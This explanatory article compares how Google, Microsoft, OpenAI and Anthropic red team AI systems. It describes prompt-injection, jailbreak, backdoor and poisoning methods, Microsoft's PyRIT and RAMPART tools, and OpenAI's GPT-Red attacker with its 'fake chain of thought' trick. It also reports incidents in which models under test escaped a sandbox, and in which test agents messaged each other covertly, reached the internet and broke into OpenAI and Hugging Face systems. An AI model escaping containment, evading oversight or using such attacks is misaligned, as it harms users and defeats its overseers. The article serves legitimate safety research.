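# AI red teaming at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

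## Four teams and what each means by red teaming

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an adversary who wants to break into it, turn it against its users, or get its help with something dangerous. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all run teams or programmes under that name, but the work differs a good deal between them. Google's AI Red Team simulates attacks on Google's own products. Microsoft's team does the same to Microsoft's products, and also looks for harmful content, including content that an ordinary user might encounter by accident. OpenAI recruits outside experts to probe its models. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team mostly studies how capable a model is in fields such as hacking and biology, where a capable enough model could help someone do large-scale harm.

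### Origin of the term

The term comes from the US military. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), citing the writer Micah Zenko, traces it to the early 1960s, when the Pentagon used war games and simulations from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to examine strategic decisions. Red stood for the Soviet Union and, by extension, any opponent. In a typical exercise, a blue team playing the United States defended against the red team.

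Computer security borrowed the arrangement. A company's red team attacks the company's own networks the way a real intruder would. The exercise exposes weaknesses, tests whether the defenders (still called the blue team) notice the intrusion and respond properly, and gives them practice. Google's general security red team has worked this way for more than a decade. Its members imitate government hackers, criminals, political activists and malicious employees, using the tools each would choose.

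AI has broadened the meaning of red teaming. Most people in the field would now count looking for hateful chatbot output as red teaming, even when an ordinary user could get that output without breaking into anything. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which covered both kinds of work. The order defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including harmful or discriminatory outputs, and added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this work. That definition allows for red teaming without an adversary, and some of the four companies use the term that way.

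### Models, systems and two kinds of attack

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, including its data, tools and software. GPT-4 is a model, and Microsoft used it to build a system called Bing Chat, a search assistant released in February 2023. Before the launch, Microsoft's responsible-AI experts red teamed GPT-4 alone, and then dozens of security and responsible-AI specialists spent hundreds of hours red teaming the whole search product.

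Two kinds of attack recur in AI red teaming. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. In an example from Fabian and Crisp, a fraudster adds a paragraph in invisible white text to an email, telling an AI-based phishing filter to classify the message as legitimate. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's testers got a model to play a scammer by assuring it that no user would be harmed.

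Prompt injection requires a system that reads outside material, and the victim is usually the person using that system. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and needs only a model. A team that cares mainly about protecting users will therefore spend more of its time on prompt injection than a team that worries about what users might do.

### Google's AI Red Team

Google has the narrowest definition of the four. Fabian and Crisp reserve "red teaming" for adversarial simulation, in which the team plays a specific attacker pursuing a specific goal from start to finish. They use a separate term, adversarial testing, for the "more atomic" work of searching for individual inputs that make a model or component misbehave.

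Trying a thousand hidden sentences on the phishing filter to see which ones change its verdict would be adversarial testing. A red-team exercise in Google's sense would start with the fraudster's goal, such as stealing an employee's password, and follow the attempt from the first email to the stolen account, checking whether anyone raised the alarm. Fabian and Crisp assign adversarial testing to the engineers who build each product, and the red team's simulations supplement it.

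Google described its AI red team in a July 2023 report by Fabian and Crisp, released at the Aspen Security Forum (Venables 2023, in *The Prompt*). A month earlier, the company had introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a conceptual scheme for protecting AI systems. SAIF applies ordinary software security practices, such as code review and supply chain control, to risks specific to AI: model theft, poisoned training data, prompt injection, and the extraction of confidential information from what the model learned. Red teaming is one of its tools, along with penetration testing, security audits and several others. Fabian and Crisp expected most attacks on AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats, which reflects the team's background as a security team that has added AI specialists.

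Daniel Fabian was Head of Google Red Teams in 2023 and had the title Director, Red Teaming by March 2026. That month, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explained in *How Google Does It* why the team concentrates on products. They argue that a model by itself is seldom an attractive target unless the attacker wants to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. The great majority of AI security problems appear only once a product lets the model see sensitive information, such as business documents, and take actions, such as unlocking a front door.

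Google's security reasoning is persuasive if the attacker wants data, money or access. It fits much less well if the attacker wants the model's knowledge, for instance of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. That attacker's target is the model itself, and Google's reasoning gives little guidance on how to test for this threat.

### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft dates its AI Red Team to 2018. CyberScoop's May 2026 article *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents* says Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the team's lead, founded it in 2019. The earlier date has better support because Bullwinkel and colleagues, including Siva Kumar himself, write that the team grew out of existing red-teaming work at the company and became official in 2018.

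In its first years, Microsoft's team looked for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models, such as classifiers that sort images or messages. Application security was still the focus in 2021. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and Bing Chat a few months later, the team increasingly tested for what Microsoft calls responsible-AI harms: hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse material. The team defines these categories with the company's Office of Responsible AI. By August 2023, Microsoft was calling AI red teaming an "umbrella term" for testing both security and responsible-AI harms.

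The change also affected which users the testers imagine. In the scheme that Bullwinkel and colleagues use to describe a test, the "actor" can be a scammer or a typical chatbot user who encounters a failure by accident. Microsoft includes well-meaning users because a system can produce harmful content for them as well as for attackers, although testing with them is not red teaming in the strict sense of acting as an adversary. This is sensible, but it means that a Microsoft red-team finding may describe an accident, while a Google one would describe an attack.

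Microsoft's red team is a central service that tests what other groups build and reports the risks, which the product groups have to fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted more than 80 operations, covering over 100 products, between 2021 and October 2024. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 100 operations in 2025 alone, one and a half times as many as the year before. These figures don't measure how much the team found.

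Microsoft also hires outside help. Over the year to mid-2026 it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in areas such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced an External Red Team Alliance. One part is a set of unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The other is a network of specialists who can join tests where the in-house team lacks the language, regional knowledge or technical background. This network looks a lot like what OpenAI set up three years earlier.

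### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

The OpenAI Red Teaming Network is a pool of outside experts whom the company calls on for testing. OpenAI first brought in outside experts in early 2022 to test DALL·E 2, its image generator. It opened the network in 2023 to replace one-off recruitment before each major release with a standing group.

OpenAI's call for applications, which closed on 1 December 2023, listed 26 fields, from chemistry and law to child safety and steganography (the hiding of messages). Applicants needed no experience with language models. Members work under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI pays them for the projects they join. OpenAI decides who tests what, and a member might contribute as little as five to ten hours in a year.

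OpenAI's definitions of red teaming are correspondingly loose. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes it as using people or AI to explore a new system's risks in a structured way. In a submission to NIST, the US standards agency, OpenAI defined it as a structured process for identifying harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Neither definition mentions an adversary.

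Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for outside testing: finding new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding specialist knowledge, and getting an independent assessment. Only stress-testing requires testers to act as attackers. A scientist who checks whether a model can write a sound laboratory protocol is assessing its competence, and testers of the voice model GPT-4o heard it unintentionally imitate a user's voice. Knowing some chemistry in the first case and listening closely in the second would help more than thinking like an attacker.

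Besides the network, OpenAI uses internal testers and automated ones, including GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models.

### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Anthropic came to this kind of red teaming through national security. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) used "adversarial testing" as a synonym for red teaming, in the same month that Google published its distinction between the two. Anthropic's earlier red-teaming research had relied on crowdworkers, but for this work biosecurity specialists spent more than 150 hours testing whether a model could give useful help with biological weapons. They used a special interface without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools, because the aim was to learn what the model could do before safeguards restricted it.

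The post appeared five days after Anthropic joined other companies at the White House in committing to test their systems for risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. It also announced that Anthropic was building a research team for this work. Logan Graham, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, leads the team. In a CV filed with the US Congress in December 2025, Graham (2025) dates the start of the job to November 2022, some months before the public announcement, and lists 15 researchers on the team, with dozens of outside contractors. Graham still led the team in July 2026, when Revell (2026), in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, reported Graham's call for common rules.

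The team's place in the company is unusual for a red team. Anthropic's early 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* placed it in the Policy organisation. Anthropic then launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, combines the Frontier Red Team with two groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy. Anthropic says the Institute's purpose is to tell the world what the company learns while building advanced AI. So Anthropic's team writes largely for governments and the public, whereas the Google team's main audience is the people who defend Google's products.

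Anthropic describes the team's mission as producing evidence of emerging risks in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and prototyping defences against them. In one project, published in June 2025, the company's Claude model ran a small automated shop in the office for about a month. In a later project, researchers used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source software libraries. Neither project involved an attacker, and much of the team's work is better described as capability evaluation, meaning tests of what a model can do, often with safeguards reduced.

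### The four side by side

| Team | What it tests | Adversary or harm it imagines | Who tests | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Red Team | Google products and features that use AI | Government hackers, criminals, activists and malicious insiders, each with a goal | In-house security staff with AI expertise | General accounts of methods, attack types and lessons; detailed attack narratives go to internal teams |
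| Microsoft AI Red Team | Models and finished products | Attackers and ordinary users; security breaches and harmful content | In-house team, with outside specialists in some areas | Lessons, selected case studies, counts of operations, open-source tools |
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network | Models and products at various stages of development | Misuse, bias, dangerous capabilities and unexpected behaviour | Paid outside experts | Selected findings in blog posts and system cards (the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards) |
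| Anthropic Frontier Red Team | What models can do, above all in security-related fields | Large-scale harm through hacking, biological weapons or autonomous AI | In-house researchers, contractors and outside experts | Research posts on capabilities and defences; sensitive biological findings go to governments and other laboratories |

The table compares four units that share a label, not four companies. Harmful content barely appears in the Google row because Google's Trust and Safety team handles content-abuse red teaming, and the AI Red Team draws on its findings. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, supplies much of the research on attacking models. Work outside the AI Red Team's remit may therefore still be done elsewhere at Google.

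The same caution applies to Anthropic, because jailbreaks are not the Frontier Red Team's main work. The company pays outsiders to find them through a bug bounty programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks of the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the bounty hunters combined. Someone who wants to know how well Anthropic resists jailbreaks should look at the bounty programme and this internal method before the Frontier Red Team's research. For prompt injection, Google's AI Red Team is best compared with Microsoft's, since both attack finished products that read other people's emails and documents.

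## How AI products are attacked, by people and by automated tools

### A Google exercise from start to finish

According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google's AI Red Team begins an exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what they can do, and what they want. The team then works out what that attacker would target and the steps they would take to reach it. For example, a criminal trying to steal passwords might have no access to Google's network but plenty of time to write emails, while a malicious employee already has a working login.

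To choose realistic methods, the team compares published research on attacking AI with where Google's products use AI. Researchers often work under laboratory conditions, and Fabian and Crisp warn that some published attacks don't work on deployed products. Google's threat intelligence groups, such as Mandiant, tell the team what real attackers are doing. Attacks on AI systems have been rare so far, so the team also has to guess what attackers will try next.

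Fabian and Crisp list six types of attack that they consider realistic enough to simulate:

- Prompt attacks put instructions into text that a model reads. A student whose sentence goes to an automatic grammar checker adds a request to just answer "correct".
- Training data extraction recovers private material that a model has memorised. An attacker types the start of a sentence about someone's absences from work, and an email autocomplete feature finishes it with details from that person's messages.
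- Backdooring changes the model itself, so that a trigger produces an output of the attacker's choice. A student retrains an essay-grading model to give top marks to any essay containing the word "Serendipity".
- Adversarial examples are inputs that cause a gross error. Someone alters a photo of themselves with what looks like noise, and an app mistakes them for a celebrity.
- Data poisoning can have the same effect as a backdoor, but the attacker tampers with the training data. Fabian and Crisp cite research suggesting that control of 0.01% of a dataset can be enough.
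- Exfiltration is theft of the model, either by copying its file or by collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation.

The invisible text in the phishing example is a prompt attack. A webmail provider passes each incoming email to a general-purpose language model, with a prompt to classify it as phishing or legitimate. The fraudster's email includes a paragraph, hidden from the recipient, that tells the model to answer "legitimate". The model receives this paragraph along with the provider's prompt and can't reliably separate the provider's instructions from the sender's words. If it follows the hidden instruction, the recipient gets no warning. The fraudster doesn't need to know how the filter works and loses nothing if the attack fails.

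In a full exercise, getting past the filter would be only one step, and some of the others might not involve AI. Backdooring a model, for example, may require access to the internal systems where engineers train it. Google's traditional red team can break into one system and move from there to the training systems, so that the AI specialists can attack.

The testers work under strict rules of engagement. They may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages, and they may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They never touch real customer data, even if they find a flaw that would expose it, and instead create synthetic accounts to attack. These limits make the tests somewhat less realistic, since a real criminal could bribe an employee or go through a supplier.

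The rules also require testers to log everything they do in detail, which leaves an audit trail and helps the defenders tell the exercise from a real intrusion. Afterwards, the red team compares the log with what the defenders noticed and missed. In the phishing case, the comparison might show that the filter let the email through but another system flagged a strange login an hour later. Google would learn more from that than from the filter's failure alone, because it would know where a real attack would have stopped.

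This kind of exercise needs a finished product, which fits Google's view that most AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product. Fabian and Rosenblatt say prompt injection has become a greater risk as AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, have moved from answering questions to running multi-step business processes. Testing the model alone could show that it follows hidden instructions, but not what an attacker could reach through them or whether another control would block the attempt.

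Google gives no count of exercises and no success rates in either account. Fabian and Crisp report only that the exercises highlighted potential weaknesses and helped Google anticipate some attacks that later appeared.

### Microsoft's wider range of findings

Microsoft has published more about individual cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues sort the findings of the company's team under five headings: the system, the actor, the methods the actor uses, the weakness those methods exploit, and the impact. The scheme draws on the 80-odd operations the team had completed by October 2024. Other Microsoft figures don't exactly match that count. *PyRIT* (2024), a paper on the team's main software tool, counts over 100 operations, and DIGIT cites the company's transparency report for 67 in 2024 alone. The counts are best read as a rough guide to the pace of the work.

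Two of the published cases show how much the scheme can cover. In the first, the team examined a service that processes video with generative AI. The weakness was an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video component. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that made the server send requests to internal resources, which outsiders normally can't reach. The attacker didn't have to manipulate a model, and an ordinary software update fixed the problem.

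In the second case, the actor was a chatbot user in emotional distress who was not trying to break the system. The testers wanted to know how the chatbot would respond and whether its replies could harm the user's mental health. A software update cannot fix this kind of weakness. The exact line between an acceptable reply and a harmful one is also hard to define, so the testers have to judge whole conversations.

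Google's AI Red Team would probably treat the video service as a normal target. The distressed user falls outside its definition of red teaming, because there is no attacker to simulate.

Microsoft's team has since done much more work on agents. It published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail in April 2025, based largely on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. After 12 months of testing deployed agents, the team added seven categories in June 2026, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes:

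- supply chain compromise, in which a plugin or other outside component carries malicious instructions in plain language
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task change what the agent is ultimately trying to do
- trust escalation between agents, in which one agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have and another believes it
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen
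- contamination of a session with early material that biases the agent's later decisions
- abuse of plugins and of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of internal details, such as the names of an agent's tools, that help an attacker plan the next step.

A tester who sends one prompt and reads one answer would miss several of these. In a contaminated session, for example, no single step may look wrong, so the tester has to follow the whole task. Microsoft reports that instructions hidden in outside content remained the most reliable way to compromise an agent, though it gives no success rate. One successful injection can also plant an instruction in an agent's long-term memory that affects later sessions.

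### PyRIT and RAMPART

Testing generative AI takes many attempts because a model can refuse a request once and comply when it is repeated, whereas a conventional software exploit usually works the same way each time. Testers also have to cover many kinds of harm in text, images, audio and video, with several strategies for each. In 2022, Microsoft's team began writing scripts to speed up testing, and in February 2024 it released the resulting toolkit, PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), as open-source software.

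One of Microsoft's demonstrations of PyRIT uses Gandalf, an online game in which a chatbot guards a password and the player tries to extract it. A person sets the objective and supplies a seed prompt, which an attacking language model uses to write a message. A converter can then change the message's form, for instance by translating it into another language. PyRIT sends the result to the chatbot and passes the reply to a scorer, which checks whether it reveals the password. If it doesn't, the attacking model reads the reply and the score and writes a new message. PyRIT stores every exchange so that people can later see which attempts came close.

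In one exercise on a Copilot, one of Microsoft's AI assistants, automation let the team choose a category of harm, generate several thousand malicious prompts and score all the replies in hours instead of weeks, according to Microsoft (2024). The reliability of the results then depends on the scorer, which can be another language model or a simpler classifier. If it tends to misclassify polite refusals as compliance, the error will recur across thousands of results.

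At Microsoft, people decide what to look for, supply the first harmful prompts, and investigate the areas where PyRIT finds signs of trouble. They also probe by hand for risks that nobody thought to write an automated test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that some tests need specialist knowledge, familiarity with other cultures, or emotional intelligence. With the distressed chatbot user, for example, a scorer can check whether a reply mentions a helpline, but a person can better judge whether the conversation as a whole would comfort the user or make things worse.

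Microsoft's *PyRIT* can now test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and includes a graphical interface for people who prefer to attack by hand. Microsoft (2025) has also built it into a testing agent for customers of Foundry, its platform for AI applications.

PyRIT is less suited to testing what agents do. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), it doesn't itself run agents, operate their tools or enforce their permissions. For example, a tester can tell a model that it has lost its administrator role and then ask it to open a restricted database. If the model agrees, the tester has learned something about the model but still doesn't know whether the surrounding software would have allowed the access.

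Microsoft's newer tool, RAMPART, fills part of this gap. The company released it in May 2026 for engineers who are still building an agent. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* explains that the tool uses PyRIT's attacks but connects to the agent itself. An engineer might write a test that asks the agent to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. RAMPART runs the task and checks which tools the agent used and what changed as a result. The test either passes or fails, and can run automatically whenever someone changes the agent's code. When the red team finds a flaw, engineers can turn the attack into a permanent test that will catch the flaw if a later change brings it back.

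Because an agent may behave differently each time, engineers can repeat a test and set a threshold for passing, such as safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. At that threshold, an agent that misbehaves 30% of the time would still have a 38% chance of passing a ten-run test. Adding runs makes this less likely, but for an action like sending out confidential files, engineers would presumably also want a much stricter threshold.

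RAMPART brings Microsoft closer to the division of labour Google described in 2023, in which product engineers do routine adversarial testing and the red team looks for what they missed.

### GPT-Red

PyRIT can use an ordinary language model as its attacker, whereas OpenAI trained one specifically for the job. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started from GPT-5.5 and trained it further by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing with each other. This took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage (training by reward) of OpenAI's recent production models.

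In each round, a defender model has to carry out a task, such as searching the web or fixing code. GPT-Red receives a malicious goal, such as getting the defender to send out a secret key. It may alter only what a real attacker could plausibly control: the text of a single web page, an email, or a few unimportant files. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the attack. After it submits a final version, automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules.

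GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it both resists the attack and completes the user's task. If it didn't have to complete the task, a defender could earn rewards by ignoring every web page it opened, which would make it safe from hidden instructions but useless for research. Training then updates both models and starts another round.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of trick. OpenAI had described a similar problem in 2024, when automated red teamers tended either to repeat known attacks or to invent new ones that didn't work. Wallace and colleagues responded by training GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. One of the more elaborate tricks to emerge was the "fake chain of thought", a passage that imitates a model's written reasoning. The defender treats the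 passage as its own earlier reasoning and acts on it.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the finished GPT-Red attacker with human testers. It uses scenarios from a public competition in which the testers hid instructions in material that an agent would read. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

Training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Wallace and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack, and did considerably better when it could first try its attacks on the defender. GPT-Red, which had the same opportunity, did better still. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. The comparison could give little credit for such originality because the scenarios were fixed in advance.

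OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to help train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against one version, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the instructions of OpenAI or of the company that built the product. Prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in content such as an email or a web page. The 0.05% can't be compared directly with the 84%, which is a share of scenarios rather than of individual attempts.

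| Result | Model attacked | Where the attack appears | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | GPT-5.1 | Outside material that the agent reads | Scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack |
| 13% | GPT-5.1 | Outside material that the agent reads | Scenarios in which human testers found a successful attack |
| Below 4% | GPT-5.6 | Outside material that the agent reads | GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded |
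| 0.05% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Messages in the chat | GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded |

GPT-Red's success rates of 84% and 0.05% therefore can't be compared to measure the effect of training. The below-4% figure is a better guide to attacks through outside material, because it comes from OpenAI's copy of the same competition. But it is still a success rate per attempt, and an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

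Both of the lower figures also come from testing GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, the attacker used to train it, although the test scenarios were new. Some of OpenAI's other tests were much harder. Wallace and colleagues held back the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, along with whole categories of task, and used them only for evaluation. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these sets, although even a perfect model would have scored below 100% on some of them because of grading errors and ambiguous cases. The most independent evidence comes from the competition's set of human-written attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after the researchers corrected one grading error, but the attacks were already fixed, so the people who wrote them could not adapt them to the new model.

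A smaller trial came closer to red teaming in Google's sense. Andon Labs had installed a vending machine in OpenAI's office, with an AI agent that talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and told it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then attacked the real agent with a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three goals. OpenAI disclosed the flaws but didn't say in its account whether anyone overseeing the machine noticed the attack, which Google's team would have wanted to know.

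GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, and OpenAI continues to use human and outside testers alongside it.

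## Testing what models can do: OpenAI's outside experts and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

GPT-Red works towards a goal someone has set. With a new model, it may not yet be clear which goals are worth setting, so OpenAI and Anthropic both bring in specialists to help identify them.

### An OpenAI campaign in four steps

OpenAI calls a round of testing a campaign. Ahmad and colleagues divide a campaign into four steps, starting with the choice of threats and testers. OpenAI's own staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early evaluation results. Ideally, each area of testing has a threat model, which states what could go wrong, who would suffer, and who or what would cause it. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity, and the risk of a model acting autonomously or seeking power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, misinformation and bias mattered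 more, so the company needed different testers. Testers can add risks to the list after they are recruited.

OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will see. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by release. Testing a later version shows which risks the safeguards have missed. The public might be unable to get a dangerous answer from the finished product even if a tester got it from an early version. If the finished product refuses, the model may still have the knowledge.

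Next, OpenAI gives the testers instructions and an interface. When it is looking for unknown risks, it often lets them explore freely. For more structured work, it may specify the threats and the format of the findings. Programmers can test through an API, which lets them send prompts from their own software, but testing in the consumer product better reflects what users will experience. OpenAI has also used special platforms that show several answers side by side. Testers typically record the prompt and response, the type of harm, how serious it is, and why they rated it that way.

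In the last step, OpenAI turns the findings into repeatable evaluations. Staff first check whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. The testers' prompts can then seed a larger test. For DALL·E 3, testers had found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts like theirs and to check whether the system refused the requests or rewrote them adequately.

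OpenAI followed the same process with the voice imitation that testers found in GPT-4o in 2024. The imitation was both a fraud risk and a product fault, since the assistant is supposed to keep to a preset voice. OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and an evaluation that detects when the model departs from that voice. The recordings also included many voices and accents, which helped OpenAI check whether the model performed and refused consistently across them. Once someone has noticed a fault like this, an evaluation can catch it in later models with little extra work.

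### The Network and other outside assessors

OpenAI intended the Red Teaming Network to supply testers for these campaigns. It asked that members have no conflicts of interest and promised to favour new perspectives in successive campaigns. Members could discuss red teaming with each other between projects.

It isn't clear whether the Network still operates in this form. OpenAI said it would consider another round of applications after the first. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) mentions "structured red teaming efforts" with outside experts but doesn't name the Network. Most of the post is about third-party assessment, which OpenAI divides into three forms.

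In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation applies its own methods. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, such organisations tested the model's ability to work autonomously for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI gave them early versions, some with fewer safeguards, and let several read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal whether a model is underperforming on purpose.

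In a methodology review, outside experts check OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. It retrained the models as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous they could become in areas such as biology and hacking. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked the experts to examine its methods and results. It changed the experiment in response to their feedback and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

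The third form is expert probing. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave biology experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. The experts worked through their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

OpenAI says expert probing differs from red teaming, which it describes here as stress-testing particular safeguards. A year earlier, Ahmad and colleagues gave a very similar example of external red teaming, in which scientists assessed the o1 models' laboratory protocols. Fewer mentions of red teaming in OpenAI's later documents would therefore not necessarily mean less outside testing.

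Expert probing is also limited because experts have to guess what a novice would find useful. Someone who has done laboratory work for twenty years may not notice that an instruction leaves out a step they would do without thinking. Researchers need to watch novices use a model to find out how much it helps them.

### Anthropic's work on biological weapons

Anthropic's method also starts with a threat model. For biological weapons, the team and its experts work out which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and reliable the model would have to be. One harmful-sounding answer often means little, because an attacker would need many correct pieces of information that fit together.

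The experts then work with the model for 100 hours or more. They spend part of that time learning to question it well and to jailbreak it, since an unskilled tester could easily underestimate its knowledge. Anthropic uses what the experts learn to build automated evaluations, which it can repeat on later models, and looks for safeguards that reduce the risk. The 2023 biology project used about 150 hours of expert time over six months. Fifteen members of OpenAI's Network would each have to work ten hours to match that total.

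Anthropic found that its model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, though infrequently in most of the areas studied. Larger models were more capable. The company thought that a model without safeguards could already speed up misuse somewhat compared with the internet alone, and that the danger might become real within two to three years. It also found that changes in training reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect the whole series of answers an attacker would need. Anthropic published only a summary because it considered the details too sensitive.

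At the time, Anthropic said an important next experiment would be to measure how much a model speeds people up compared with a search engine. Such an experiment tests uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also assessed six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credited none of them with a trial of this kind.

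These results can affect a release. In February 2025, according to TIME, Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days after a controlled trial raised concern that the model might help people make biological weapons. That May, the company launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that, in internal tests, Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices.

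A later trial gives some reason for caution in interpreting such results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices do practical work in a laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

This is compatible with Anthropic's findings because the trials measured different things. A novice with a good written plan may still contaminate a sample or fail to see why an experiment isn't working. Anthropic's groups were also so small that one or two unusually able people could have shifted the average. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about practical laboratory work, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit and may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

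### From hacking exercises to Project Glasswing

The Frontier Red Team's work on hacking has produced clearer signs of progress, partly because success is easier to check. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text called the flag. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of one set, designed for high-school competitions, to solving nearly all of it. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* also reports results on Cybench, a harder set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of those challenges within five attempts, compared with about 5% for the company's best model a year earlier.

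The team also entered Claude in hacking competitions designed for people. By August 2025, Claude was often finishing in the top 25% but still trailed the best human teams on the hardest challenges, according to Anthropic.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in real software without human help. The Next Web's *Anthropic's most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) reports that, during an internal test, the model got out of the sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, and then emailed a researcher to say so. Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic offered it only to approved partners doing defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

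That June, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

The difference matters for Glasswing because an attacker needs to turn a flaw into a working break-in, which is where Epoch AI saw the jump, while a defender mainly needs to find and fix the flaw. A working exploit can still help show which repairs are urgent. The case for keeping the model from the public was therefore stronger than the evidence that it would help defenders find many more flaws than they already could. Anthropic has continued the defensive work and now offers open-source projects a vulnerability scanner that draws on its experience with Glasswing.

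### Tests that reached real systems

Capability evaluations often run a model without the filters and monitoring of its public version, so testers depend heavily on the test environment to contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that models under test had acted against real organisations.

OpenAI's case was the largest. Its models were attempting ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, gained access to the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but no OpenAI customer data was affected.

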